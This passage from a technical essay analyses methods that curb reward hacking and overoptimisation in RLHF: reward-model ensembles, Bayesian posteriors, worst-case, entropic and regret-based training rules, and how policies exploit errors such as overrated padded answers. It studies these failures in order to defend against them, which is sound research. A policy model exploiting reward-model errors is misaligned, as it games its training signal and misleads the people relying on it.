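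$$\ell_i = \Big(r_i(x,y_w) - \alpha\big[\hat p - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2 + \Big(r_i(x,y_l) + \alpha\big[\hat p - \tfrac12\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale. If the first model gives the preferred response an 88% chance, the targets are $0.38\alpha$ for that response and $-0.38\alpha$ for the other. Each comparison goes to one head at random, so every head learns from about 20% of the data.

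To score a new response, all five heads evaluate it, and the mean from the head with the smallest $\sigma_i$ becomes the nominal reward $\hat r$. This choice happens afresh for every response, so the nominal reward model is a patchwork of the five heads. The policy then maximises a mixture of its nominal value and its worst-case value:

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\, J(\pi, \hat r) + (1-\lambda) \min_{i} J(\pi, r_i),$$

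where $J(\pi, r)$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary RLHF on the nominal reward, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the worst case alone.

In this formula, one head is the worst case for the whole policy. The experiments seem to use the pointwise minimum instead, since Yan and colleagues describe choosing the minimum reward and note that its range is narrower than that of the individual heads' rewards.

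A toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses motivates the method. An ideal annotator compares the best response to each prompt with two others, so most responses never appear in a comparison. A single reward model trained on these data led to a suboptimal policy. Adding three more reward models, trained from different random seeds, and setting $\lambda = 0.4$ recovered the best policy. However, every reward model in the toy problem learns directly from the annotator's comparisons, whereas the heads in the language-model version learn from another reward model.

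### Small gains on capability benchmarks

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO for 800 steps at six values of $\lambda$ and tested the policies on 16 benchmarks. Fifteen of these are scored by accuracy, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the average difference from ordinary RLHF over these fifteen, recomputed from the published scores.

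| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Average difference from ordinary RLHF, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.2% | −0.24 |
| $\lambda = 0$ (worst case alone) | 35.7% | +1.00 |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 35.7% | +1.00 |
| $\lambda = 0.4$ | 36.2% | +1.06 |
| $\lambda = 0.6$ | 36.4% | +0.89 |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 33.9% | +0.62 |
| $\lambda = 1$ (ordinary RLHF) | 31.5% | 0 |

Yan and colleagues report larger gains, 2.42% at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 2.03% at $\lambda = 0.6$. These gains are relative, and one can reproduce them by dividing each benchmark's difference by the starting model's accuracy on that benchmark, then averaging. GSM8K alone accounts for 40% of the gain at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 49% of the gain at $\lambda = 0.6$.

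These results only weakly support mixing in the nominal reward. The pure worst case came within 0.06 points of the best mixture, although Yan and colleagues expected it to be too conservative. Most of the benefit comes from including a substantial worst-case term.

Even that benefit rests on very few runs. The paper reports no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, and every difference in the table uses the same single run of ordinary RLHF. If that run was unlucky, all five comparisons look better than they should. The remaining benchmark, EQ-Bench, tests emotional understanding and gives some idea of the noise. The same untrained starting model scores 61.7 in the 200-step results and 64.9 in the 800-step results. That 3.2-point difference is larger than the 2.9 points separating $\lambda = 0.4$ from ordinary RLHF at 800 steps.

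A bigger limitation is that the benchmarks don't measure preferences. They test skills such as arithmetic, reading and answering science questions, whereas the reward models learned which conversational replies people (or GPT-4) like better. Yan and colleagues didn't compare the trained policies' replies or track their quality with a gold reward during training. The fall in GSM8K accuracy under ordinary RLHF could be overoptimisation, but a policy can also get worse at mathematics while becoming better at what annotators asked for. They also didn't compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, so robust training may have helped partly by keeping the policy closer to that model. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robust policies ended up scoring higher than the starting model on GSM8K and most of the other benchmarks.

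Two further experiments support some form of caution. Training on the lowest of the five scores beat training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, lost on three and tied on one. Training on the mean gave results in between, and performance tended to decline late in training.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the heads' scores with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most with a single random reward, less with the minimum of five random rewards, and least when every reward was zero. They conclude that the minimum helps by narrowing the range of rewards. The minimum of five independent standard normal draws does have a smaller standard deviation than a single draw (0.67 versus 1), but their mean has an even smaller one (0.45), so by this argument averaging should have been safer than taking the minimum.

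### Does the standard deviation measure confidence?

Yan and colleagues use $\sigma_i$ to decide which head to trust, and they argue that it reflects the head's confidence. The loss doesn't support a strong version of this claim. For a response with target $t$, averaging over the random draw $a$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[(\mu_i + a\,\sigma_i - t)^2\big] = (\mu_i - t)^2 + \sigma_i^2.$$

This is lowest at $\mu_i = t$ and $\sigma_i = 0$. A head that can't predict the target well still does best by setting $\sigma_i$ to zero, since any randomness only adds to the loss. The usual way to train such an output is to maximise a Gaussian likelihood, which means minimising

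$$\log \sigma_i + \frac{(\mu_i - t)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

If a head's errors on some type of response are typically about 0.5, this loss is lowest when $\sigma_i$ is about 0.5. A smaller value increases the second term and a larger one increases the first, a trade-off that the squared-error loss doesn't have.

Yan and colleagues argue from how $\sigma_i$ changes during training, not from its value at the endpoint. The average gradient with respect to $\sigma_i$ is $2\sigma_i$, so $\sigma_i$ keeps shrinking, and they interpret a smaller value as higher confidence. This argument has some merit, because training stops before $\sigma_i$ reaches zero everywhere, and $\sigma_i$ should shrink most on responses similar to those that appear often in the head's training data.

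Suppose a head computes $\sigma_i$ as a weighted sum of two features, with both weights starting at 0.5, and every training response has features $(1, 0)$. Training drives the first weight to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The head then outputs 0 for familiar responses and 0.5 for a response with features $(0, 1)$, which is a usable warning that the response is unfamiliar. But the size of that output depends on the starting weight, and if the second weight had started at 0.1, the head would output 0.1 for the same response. When heads start from different weights, one may have the smallest $\sigma_i$ on an unfamiliar response only because its weights started lowest.

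So at best $\sigma_i$ measures how much training a head has had on similar responses. It can't detect errors on familiar responses, because the target $t$ doesn't appear in its average gradient. If the data are full of padded answers that the first reward model overrates, $\sigma_i$ will be small for those answers.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, objects on different grounds, classing Yan and colleagues' Gaussian heads as modelling noise in the reward itself, not ignorance of what the reward is. That would be the natural reading if the heads were trained with a likelihood loss, but nothing in the loss they use makes $\sigma_i$ match the noise either.

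Yan and colleagues report one result relevant to choosing the head with the smallest $\sigma_i$. The nominal reward predicted preferences correctly 75.6% of the time, against 74.5% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data. The improvement could instead come from the different loss or from using several heads. Comparing the nominal reward with a randomly chosen head, or with the average of all five, would show whether choosing by $\sigma_i$ helps, but they don't report such a comparison.

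The worst-case term depends instead on how the five heads' means differ, and the shared source of their targets matters more here. Each head learns from a different fifth of the comparisons, but all the targets come from the first reward model's probabilities. If that model overrates padding, so do the targets for all five heads. Splitting the data at random gives the heads different errors in copying the first model, not different explanations of what people chose. Fisch and colleagues, by contrast, built their ensemble members to differ in how they reward length.

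Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully prevent reward hacking when all the heads make similar errors. For future work, they suggest combining reward models built on different base models. The five reward models they examined, with 8 to 177 billion parameters, ranked pairs correctly between 79% and 95% of the time. The standard deviations of the models' scores ranged from 2.6 to 4.5, so the scores would need rescaling before taking a minimum across models. Yan and colleagues didn't train a policy against this mixed set.

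### Approximating a posterior

Other methods start from an explicit prior and likelihood. The most common is the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable weights $\hat\theta$ and fits a Gaussian to the posterior around them. For a reward that is linear in features $\phi$, with a Gaussian prior of precision $\tau$, the result is

$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1}), \qquad H = \tau I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} \hat p\,(1-\hat p)\,(\phi_w - \phi_l)(\phi_w - \phi_l)^\top.$$

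Comparisons between responses with nearly equal rewards add the most information. Like Zhu and colleagues' ellipsoid, the posterior doesn't narrow in directions along which the compared responses never differ. The designer sets its width in those directions through $\tau$. This is how $\sigma_i$ should behave, and here it follows from the calculation.

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) applied this to LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen language model. They treat the reward as approximately linear in those weights near $\hat\theta$, which gives each response a mean reward and a variance. They then subtract a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance from the mean.

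Yang and colleagues tested the method with a gold reward, which Yan and colleagues' study lacks. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold scores, and a 70-million-parameter proxy learned from its labels. Best-of-$n$ sampling then chose among up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, gold reward eventually fell as $n$ grew. The uncertainty penalty gave considerably higher gold rewards at large $n$. Ordinary ensembles also clearly beat a single proxy, and applying the Laplace approximation to each member improved them further. The paper's conclusion extends the finding to reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-$n$. The proxy was also very small, even for 2024.

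A version that needs less computation puts the posterior on the final layer alone and keeps the rest of the network fixed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does this for a head of about 512 parameters and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people for next. This use is less demanding than robust training because a poor uncertainty estimate wastes some questions, whereas in robust training it can let the policy exploit an error in the reward model.

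These methods often attach a variance to each response's own reward, which brings back the problem of the arbitrary constant, because comparisons never narrow the posterior for that constant. If the constant has a standard deviation of 10, and two responses have further independent standard deviations of 1 and 2, their total standard deviations are 10.05 and 10.20. A penalty on the standard deviation then barely distinguishes the responses, though one is twice as uncertain as the other apart from the constant. A penalty on the variance would still separate them, since their variances are 101 and 104. Measuring uncertainty about the difference between two rewards solves the problem because the constant cancels.

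*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does measure a difference. Algorithms such as GRPO raise the probability of a response if it scores above the average of its group, so an error that flips the sign of this advantage pushes the policy the wrong way. The method asks how far the final layer's weights would have to move to flip the sign. Write $A_j$ for the advantage of response $j$ and $u_j$ for the difference between its features and the group's average. The distance is

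$$\frac{|A_j|}{\|u_j\|}\ \text{ for a ball around the weights,} \qquad \frac{|A_j|}{\sqrt{u_j^\top H^{-1} u_j}}\ \text{ for the posterior's ellipsoid.}$$

Under the Gaussian posterior, a distance of 1 in the second expression means a 16% chance that the sign is wrong, and a distance of 2 means about a 2% chance. According to the appendix, the robust and Bayesian versions differ in two separate choices: the shape of the set, and whether to use the worst case or a probability. A designer could combine the posterior's shape with a worst-case rule, which is roughly what AdvPO does.

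Ensembles can also approximate a posterior if their members start out different enough. *RewardUQ* trains 20 small networks on top of the same fixed features and penalizes each one for moving away from its random starting weights. Where the comparisons provide little information, each network stays near its starting point, so the networks still disagree. This is related to epistemic neural networks, which take a random index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives one plausible reward function. An ensemble is the special case in which the index selects a member.

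*RewardUQ* compared these 20 networks with three alternatives: a Bayesian final layer, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied scores. It used base models of up to 32 billion parameters and a metric that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings but lost to the 20 networks on UltraFeedback, one of three training datasets. The base model mattered more than the method. Final-layer approaches improved a great deal when they started from a network already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. This makes sense because a posterior over the final layer treats the features as known. *RewardUQ* didn't train any policies, so its results don't show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

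### Ignorance and disagreement

A reward can be uncertain because there are too few comparisons, or because people want different things. The table compares a padded answer with a plain one in three situations. The first column of numbers is the posterior standard deviation of the average reward gap between the two answers, starting from a prior with standard deviation 2. The second is the spread of that gap from person to person.

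| Situation | Predicted preference | Ignorance about the gap | Spread between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons | 50% | 2.00 | Unknown |
| 1,000 comparisons, everyone indifferent | 50% | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1,000 comparisons, half the people at +2 and half at −2 | 50% | 0.06 | 2 |

If nobody has compared two answers, the members of an ensemble that approximates the posterior will give widely different estimates of the reward gap between them. If many people have compared the answers and were either indifferent or strongly but evenly divided, every member will estimate a gap close to zero, because each is fitted to the same pooled choices. A policy trained against the worst member is therefore cautious where comparisons are missing, but treats strong disagreement as if it were indifference.

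*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) addresses disagreement among annotators. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects annotators' judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. The method estimates a distribution of scores for each response rather than a single score. A wide distribution can reveal hidden context, and a cautious designer can optimise a low quantile of the distribution instead of its average.

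Such a distribution is hard to recover from comparisons. The table's last two situations produce the same data if each annotator judges the pair once. Similarly, a reward gap of 2 with normal noise of standard deviation 2 gives a preference rate of about 78%, and so does a gap of 1.24 with no noise. One pair's preference rate can't separate these explanations, but comparing many pairs or asking the same person several times can help. *Distributional Preference Learning* leaves open when its method estimates the distribution correctly. Where there are no comparisons, the method's estimated spread is an extrapolation, just as any other reward model's score would be.

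*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) represents two kinds of uncertainty separately. A random variable for each response captures ambiguity in people's preferences, and a distribution over the final layer's weights captures uncertainty due to limited data. This separation is useful because collecting more comparisons reduces only the second kind.

Differences between people's preferences can sometimes be treated as uncertainty about one person's preferences, though. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a posterior over rewards from a few demonstrations supplied at the time of use. If those demonstrations come from the person the model is serving, a few more can reduce that uncertainty.

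Yan and colleagues' ensemble can't make this distinction. Their first reward model turns any dispute into a single probability, and the heads then learn that probability while their standard deviations shrink. Yet they show that disagreement is common. On 209 pairs, trained in-house annotators and annotators from the general public gave the same verdict 70% of the time, with ties allowed, and opposite verdicts 4.5%. They also report that GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators 64% of the time on 85 examples, which were chosen mainly because the two human groups disagreed. That rate isn't comparable with the 70%, though they treat it as a drop.

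### The minimum depends on the number of members

Even with a perfect posterior, if training uses the lowest score in the ensemble, the seemingly technical choice of how many members to include determines how cautious the training is. Suppose each member's score for a response is an independent draw from a Gaussian posterior, so that the true reward is in effect one more draw. Adding members then lowers the minimum score on average.

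| Members | Average distance of the minimum below the mean, in standard deviations | Chance that the true reward is at least the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |

The last column is $K/(K+1)$ for $K$ members, because each of the $K+1$ draws is equally likely to be the lowest. People's preferences are the same in every row, but a developer who buys more computing power and goes from 5 members to 20 gets a more conservative policy, perhaps without intending to.

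In Yan and colleagues' objective, lowering $\lambda$ and adding heads both make the reward estimate more cautious. If the nominal reward is about average, the mixture lies $(1-\lambda) \times 1.16$ standard deviations below the mean with five independent heads. At $\lambda = 0.4$ that is 0.70, which is closer to the mean than the minimum of three heads would be. With ten heads, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.55 for the same level of caution. So the best value of $\lambda$ in their experiment is specific to an ensemble of five.

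How far the minimum falls below the mean also depends on how correlated the heads' errors are. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum of five heads is only 0.37 standard deviations below the mean, because the heads share most of their error. The heads in the Yan ensemble share a base model and a source of targets, so their errors may well be strongly correlated.

Intervals based on a posterior's standard deviation still require choosing how many standard deviations to include. *RewardUQ* uses 2 for the ensemble of 20 networks and 0.5 for the Bayesian final layer. For the final layer, it also leaves the factors $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ out of $H$ to save computation. Those factors are never above a quarter, so wherever the data outweigh the prior, the reported standard deviation is at most half what the full formula would give. The final-layer intervals are therefore narrower than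 a correctly computed Gaussian interval of ±0.5 standard deviations, which would cover the truth 38% of the time.

A subtraction from the reward, however large, affects the policy only if it differs between responses. Yan and colleagues argue for using the minimum score across the ensemble because scoring a response too low does less damage than scoring it too high. But the minimum helps only if it lowers the scores of misjudged responses more than those of others, which requires the ensemble members' scores to vary more on the misjudged responses.

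Five members give only a rough measure of that spread. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a variance estimated from five Gaussian draws has a relative error of about 71%. Some responses will look safe only because all five members overrate them, and training pushes the policy toward those responses. Suppose 100 responses have the same posterior, with independent errors, and the policy picks the one with the highest minimum score over five members. The true reward of that response falls below its five-member minimum about 63% of the time, compared with 17% for a response chosen in advance.

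## Should the policy be trained against the worst member of the set?

After choosing a set of reward models, the developer must also choose a rule for using it to train the policy. One such rule is to train against the worst member. It suits a developer who mainly wants to avoid disasters, but it can give up much of the possible improvement. Other rules average the members, penalise their spread, or compare the policy with the best one available under each reward. Changing the rule can have exactly the same effect as changing the set, so it makes little sense to judge one without the other.

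### Averaging the members leaves no caution

Suppose $K$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, with mean $\bar r$ and variance $s^2$. Three common rules turn these into a single training score:

$$\bar r, \qquad \min_i r_i, \qquad \bar r - c\,s^2,$$

where the developer chooses $c$. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the differences with ten reward models, eight of which like a suspicious response while two flag it. Say the eight score it 2 and the two score it −2, and all ten give a safe response 1. The mean for the suspicious response is 1.2, so averaging prefers it. The minimum is −2, so that rule prefers the safe response. The variance is 2.84, and the variance rule also prefers the safe response if $c$ is above 0.07.

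A Bayesian who wants the highest expected reward would use the mean. Reward enters the RLHF objective $J(\pi, r)$ only as an average, so for any posterior $p$ over reward functions

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\big[J(\pi, r)\big] = J\big(\pi,\ \mathbb{E}_p[r]\big).$$

The right-hand side is ordinary RLHF on the posterior mean. Ensembles with the same mean reward function give the same policy, however much their members disagree. The prior may lower scores that few comparisons support, but the mean already includes that effect. A developer needs a further reason to be more cautious, such as caring more about a loss than an equal gain, or distrusting the posterior.

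Research on learning from logged data often uses the percentile criterion, which maximises the return that a policy exceeds with a chosen posterior probability. For a Gaussian posterior and a probability of 95%, that return is the earlier bound, 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objects that this criterion ignores average performance, even when several policies tie.

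Hahami and colleagues also consider a Bayesian derivation that can favour uncertain responses. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response counts as optimal and averages that probability over the posterior. This gives a score of $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is never below the mean. With $\beta = 4$, the suspicious response scores 1.46. Both versions use the same posterior, and Hahami and colleagues adopt the cautious one to prevent reward hacking.

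### An adversary who reweights the members

The cautious version imagines an adversary who can shift weight towards the pessimistic members but pays for doing so. If the posterior gives member $i$ the weight $p_i$, the adversary picks new weights $q_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The solution uses the same algebra as the optimal RLHF policy. Moving the scores inside the logarithm turns the expression into

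$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^*) - \beta \log \sum_i p_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}, \qquad q_i^* \propto p_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}.$$

The first term reaches its minimum of zero when $q = q^*$, which leaves the entropic rule, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. A large $\beta$ penalizes reweighting heavily, so the weights stay near the posterior and the score approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks, nearly all the weight moves to the lowest member and the score approaches the minimum.

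For a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the entropic score is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $c = 1/(2\beta)$. For other posteriors the two rules can differ badly, as they do for the suspicious response:

| $\beta$ | Weight on the two low members | Entropic rule | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 93% | −0.46 | −0.22 |
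| 0.25 | Nearly 100% | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At $\beta = 0.25$ the variance rule gives a score far below −2, which is lower than any member's score and so lower than any reweighting of the members could produce. The penalty can grow without limit because a Gaussian has no lowest value.

The value −4.49 is absurd if the ten members are the only hypotheses. If they are a sample from a wider posterior, the true reward could be lower than all of them, though eight scores of 2 and two of −2 don't look much like a Gaussian sample. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the variance rule is too pessimistic at small $\beta$, but they still recommend it as the default because a handful of members is too few to estimate much about a distribution beyond its mean and variance.

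Hahami and colleagues also present $c = 1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default that needs no tuning. But $\beta$ sets the strength of two different penalties here. In RLHF it penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and in the entropic rule it penalizes the adversary for moving away from the posterior. They say that the two strengths need not be equal and that they equate them "for simplicity", so the default is a convention. It makes the adversary stronger whenever a developer relaxes the KL penalty, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the variance rule would score the suspicious response at −13. Their claim that averaging is enough under a heavy KL penalty depends on the same convention. The paper is purely theoretical, so it provides no evidence that the convention works.

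### How a posterior becomes an uncertainty set

The adversary's weights connect the Bayesian ensemble to the target class. Instead of charging for reweighting, suppose the developer caps it at some amount $\rho$. The rewards that the adversary can produce then form a set:

$$\mathcal{S}_\rho = \Big\{ \textstyle\sum_i q_i r_i \,:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) \le \rho \Big\}.$$

With $\rho = 0$, the set contains only the posterior mean. With $K$ equally weighted members and $\rho = \log K$, the adversary can put all the weight on any one member, so the set contains every weighted average of the members. This is the convex hull from the minimax theorem, and training against it optimizes the ordinary worst-case objective for a list of reward models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to robust planning, likewise describes the worst case over several models as the lowest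 value over all weightings of them.

In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Xu and Mannor (2010) assume that the distribution of the unknown parameters is only partly known, through a series of nested sets that each contain the parameters with a stated probability. They look for the policy that does best under the most adversarial distribution consistent with those probabilities. This problem also reduces to a worst case over a single uncertainty set.

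The plain worst case ignores how many members agree, and limiting the weights fixes this. In the earlier example, nine copies of reward model B and one of its opposite, C, kept the policy at the reference policy. B scores a plain, a padded and a bad answer $(1, -1, 0)$, and C scores them $(-1, 1, 0)$. If each copy has a posterior weight of 10% and $\rho = 0.1$, the adversary can raise C's weight only to about 26%. The worst available reward is then roughly $(0.49, -0.49, 0)$. With $\beta = 1$, the robust policy gives the three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.19 and 0.31, so it has learned most of the preference that B encodes. The adversary needs $\rho \approx 0.51$ to cancel B completely.

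In this framework, a Bayesian ensemble and a target class differ in where their weights come from. The ensemble supplies them, although their quality depends on how well it approximates a posterior. A target class has no weights unless the designer assigns them. Both approaches need a value for $\rho$, and neither accounts for reward models outside its set.

The set $\mathcal{S}_\rho$ uses one choice of weights for the whole policy. Hahami and colleagues instead apply their rule to each response separately, which brings back the extra strictness of the pointwise minimum.

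### The case for the worst case, and its price

The worst-case rule is attractive because it needs no probabilities and, if the set contains the true reward, guarantees a minimum for the policy's true value. Training on a single model gives no such guarantee. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves this with a planning problem that has only two possible models of the environment. The policy that is optimal for one model can do about as badly under the other as an arbitrary policy, while the robust policy does much better, and the gap grows with the planning horizon. The theorem doesn't show that such problems are common, and it concerns uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions, not about rewards.

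When the members represent groups of people, the rule also has the egalitarian justification that Chakraborty and colleagues give.

A known defect is that two policies can tie under the worst-case rule even though one does better under other members of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* suggests choosing the tied policy with the highest total value across the models. RLHF avoids the problem because the KL penalty makes the robust policy unique. Any policy that did at least as well as this one under every member would also maximise the worst case, so it would have to be the same policy.

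The main objection is that a policy trained against the worst member of the set may be mediocre under every member. It goes back at least to 2006, when Xu and Mannor argued in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* that worst-case planning treats the best estimate of the parameters as just another member of the set. That estimate may be close to the truth, in which case a policy's performance under it is informative. Xu and Mannor also pointed out that the results depend heavily on the uncertainty set, which people often choose ad hoc.

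Xu and Mannor's remedy is the $\lambda$-weighted mixture of nominal and worst-case value that Yan and colleagues later used for language models. They prove that every policy with the highest nominal value among policies with the same worst-case value maximises this mixture for some $\lambda$. For small planning problems with uncertain rewards, they compute the policies for all values of $\lambda$ at once, so the decision-maker can see the whole trade-off before choosing.

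One of their examples is deciding when to replace an ageing machine whose running costs are uncertain. Planning for the nominal costs alone gives a total cost of 16.8 in the nominal case and 29.3 in the worst case. Planning for the worst case alone gives 18.8 and 25.7, which is about 12% more in the nominal case and about 12% less in the worst case. The mixtures lie in between. With a language model, each value of $\lambda$ requires a separate training run, so a developer sees only a few points on the curve. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the pure worst case did nearly as well as the best mixture.

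The mixture looks like a softer rule, but it is also a pure worst case over a smaller set. Because value is linear in the reward and the two shares of the KL penalty add up to one,

$$\lambda J(\pi, \hat r) + (1-\lambda)\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} J(\pi, r) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{S}} J\big(\pi,\ \lambda \hat r + (1-\lambda) r\big).$$

Each member moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the nominal reward, and the policy is then trained against the worst of the moved members. People who object to the worst-case rule may therefore want the same policy as people who object to the size of the set.

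In the padding example, with $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy's reward subtracted, suppose the set contains models A and B and the nominal reward is A, which scores the three answers $(1, 3, 0)$. The mixture replaces B with $(1, 4\lambda - 1, 0)$. For any $\lambda$ up to about 0.41, the compromise reward $(1, 0.62, 0)$ is an average of the two members, so the policy is the same as under the pure worst case. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it is no longer an average of them, and the policy pads 52% of the time instead of 33%. A developer who tried only $\lambda = 0$, 0.2 and 0.4 would wrongly conclude that $\lambda$ doesn't matter.

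### Comparing with the best policy for the same reward

Worst-case value treats a reward model as a threat if every policy does badly under it, even when the developer could do nothing about it. Wang and colleagues minimise worst-case regret instead. Regret is the gap between the trained policy and the best policy for the same reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, r) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', r) - J(\pi, r).$$

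Adding a constant to every score raises both terms of the regret equally, so regret doesn't depend on the reward's arbitrary zero point. Worst-case value does depend on it unless a reference reward is subtracted.

Wang and colleagues don't use a KL penalty, but including one shows how the rule applies to a target class. The regret is then $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$, where $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy for $r$, by the identity that gave the exact solution to RLHF. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore means minimising the policy's largest divergence from any member's optimal policy. The results for A and B follow, with gains measured relative to the reference policy, after the KL penalty.

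| Rule | Plain | Padded | Bad | Gain if A is right | Gain if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mean of A and B | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.31 | −0.12 |

The most that any policy could gain is 0.74 if A is right and 0.31 if B is right. The regret rule leaves the policy 0.43 short of the maximum in either case. It leads to slightly more padding than maximizing the average reward would, because missing A's large gain would cause more regret. But it doesn't guarantee that the policy will do at least as well as the reference policy. A developer releasing an update to a model that already works may well want that guarantee more than a smaller regret.

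Wang and colleagues apply the rule to a ball around the learned scores, not to a list of models. For each prompt, the set contains every vector of scores $s$ whose total absolute difference from the learned scores $\hat r$ is at most $\delta$:

$$\sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i| \le \delta.$$

Under the value rule, the adversary subtracts the entire budget $\delta$ from whichever response the policy produces most often, whatever its score. The optimal policy divides its probability evenly among a few top-scoring responses, or among all of them if $\delta$ is large enough. Under the regret rule, the adversary adds the budget to one response $k$. The best policy in that case always produces $k$ and earns $\hat r_k + \delta$, while the trained policy collects the addition only a share $\pi_k$ of the time. The worst-case regret is therefore

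$$\max_k \Big\{ \hat r_k - \sum_i \pi_i \hat r_i + \delta(1 - \pi_k) \Big\}.$$

The danger comes from responses that score well but the policy rarely produces. The optimal policy has a water-filling form. Each response except the top-scoring one gets probability $(\hat r_i - t)/\delta$ if its score is above a threshold $t$, and zero otherwise. The top-scoring response gets the remaining probability. As $\delta$ grows, the threshold falls and more responses receive some probability.

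With A's scores and $\delta = 6$, the threshold is about −0.67. The regret policy produces the padded answer 61% of the time, the plain one 28% and the bad one 11%, while the value policy produces each a third of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned scores rank the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the value policy. This only weakly supports the regret policy, because when the ranking is correct, a policy that always produces the top-scoring response beats both. When the ranking is wrong at the top, the value policy can earn more. For example, if the true reward is B's, which lies within the set, the regret policy averages −0.33 and the value policy averages 0.

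Wang and colleagues also show that their bound for the value rule depends on how heavily a policy uses responses that the data cover poorly, while their bound for regret depends on how much policies differ in that use, since any shared use cancels out. But a value objective that subtracts a reference reward also compares two policies, as in Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, so some of regret's advantage comes from having a baseline, which Wang and colleagues' value rule lacks.

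For very large $\delta$, both policies spread evenly over all possible responses. A language model would then produce random text, whereas maximizing worst-case value with a KL penalty and a subtracted reference reward would return it to the reference policy. Training never gets near that limit because it uses only 16 sampled responses per prompt. The algorithm adds a bonus to sampled responses with high scores and low probability. Individual responses have tiny probabilities, so Wang and colleagues rescale the probabilities within each group of 16 and scale down the budget to match. The water-filling theorem doesn't cover this practical approximation.

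They use the gold reward model to set the budget. They score responses from the initial policy with both the proxy and the gold model, and use the average total difference per prompt as a starting estimate of $\delta$. In the best-performing version, the budget then grows in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, because they expect reward errors to increase as the policy drifts. They tune the remaining settings on held-out prompts scored by the gold model. The multiplier they chose for the growing budget was 10, the largest value they tried.

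The main benchmark uses the half-billion-parameter policy described earlier. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, measured as the improvement over the initial policy.

| Training rule | Peak gold reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, bonus shared among responses, growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| Worst-case regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
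| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 33.3 |

Both regret versions did much better than worst-case value, but the simpler one was no better than plain PPO. The advantage over non-robust training therefore seems to depend on sharing the bonus and letting the budget grow. According to the appendix, the value method had a fixed budget, so it differs from the method in the top row in more than the decision rule. The peaks are averages over five seeds, but the paper prints no error estimates for them.

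The experiment also relied heavily on the gold model to label the 20,000 pairs used to fine-tune the proxy, help set the budget and measure the result. The gold model never supplied the reward during policy training, but a developer whose gold standard is human judgement would still have to pay for all that labelling, and could spend the same money on a better reward model. That alternative looks attractive because the methods ended with similar results when Wang and colleagues used a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, and differed more when agreement was 73.6%.

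One benchmark can show that worst-case value over a particular ball is too pessimistic and that a tuned regret method can beat it there, but it can't establish which rule is better for a target class or a Bayesian ensemble. The ball lets the adversary change the score of any response, even when thousands of comparisons support that score, whereas the members of a target class or ensemble restrict which errors the adversary may choose.

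## Do ensemble members disagree where the reward is wrong?

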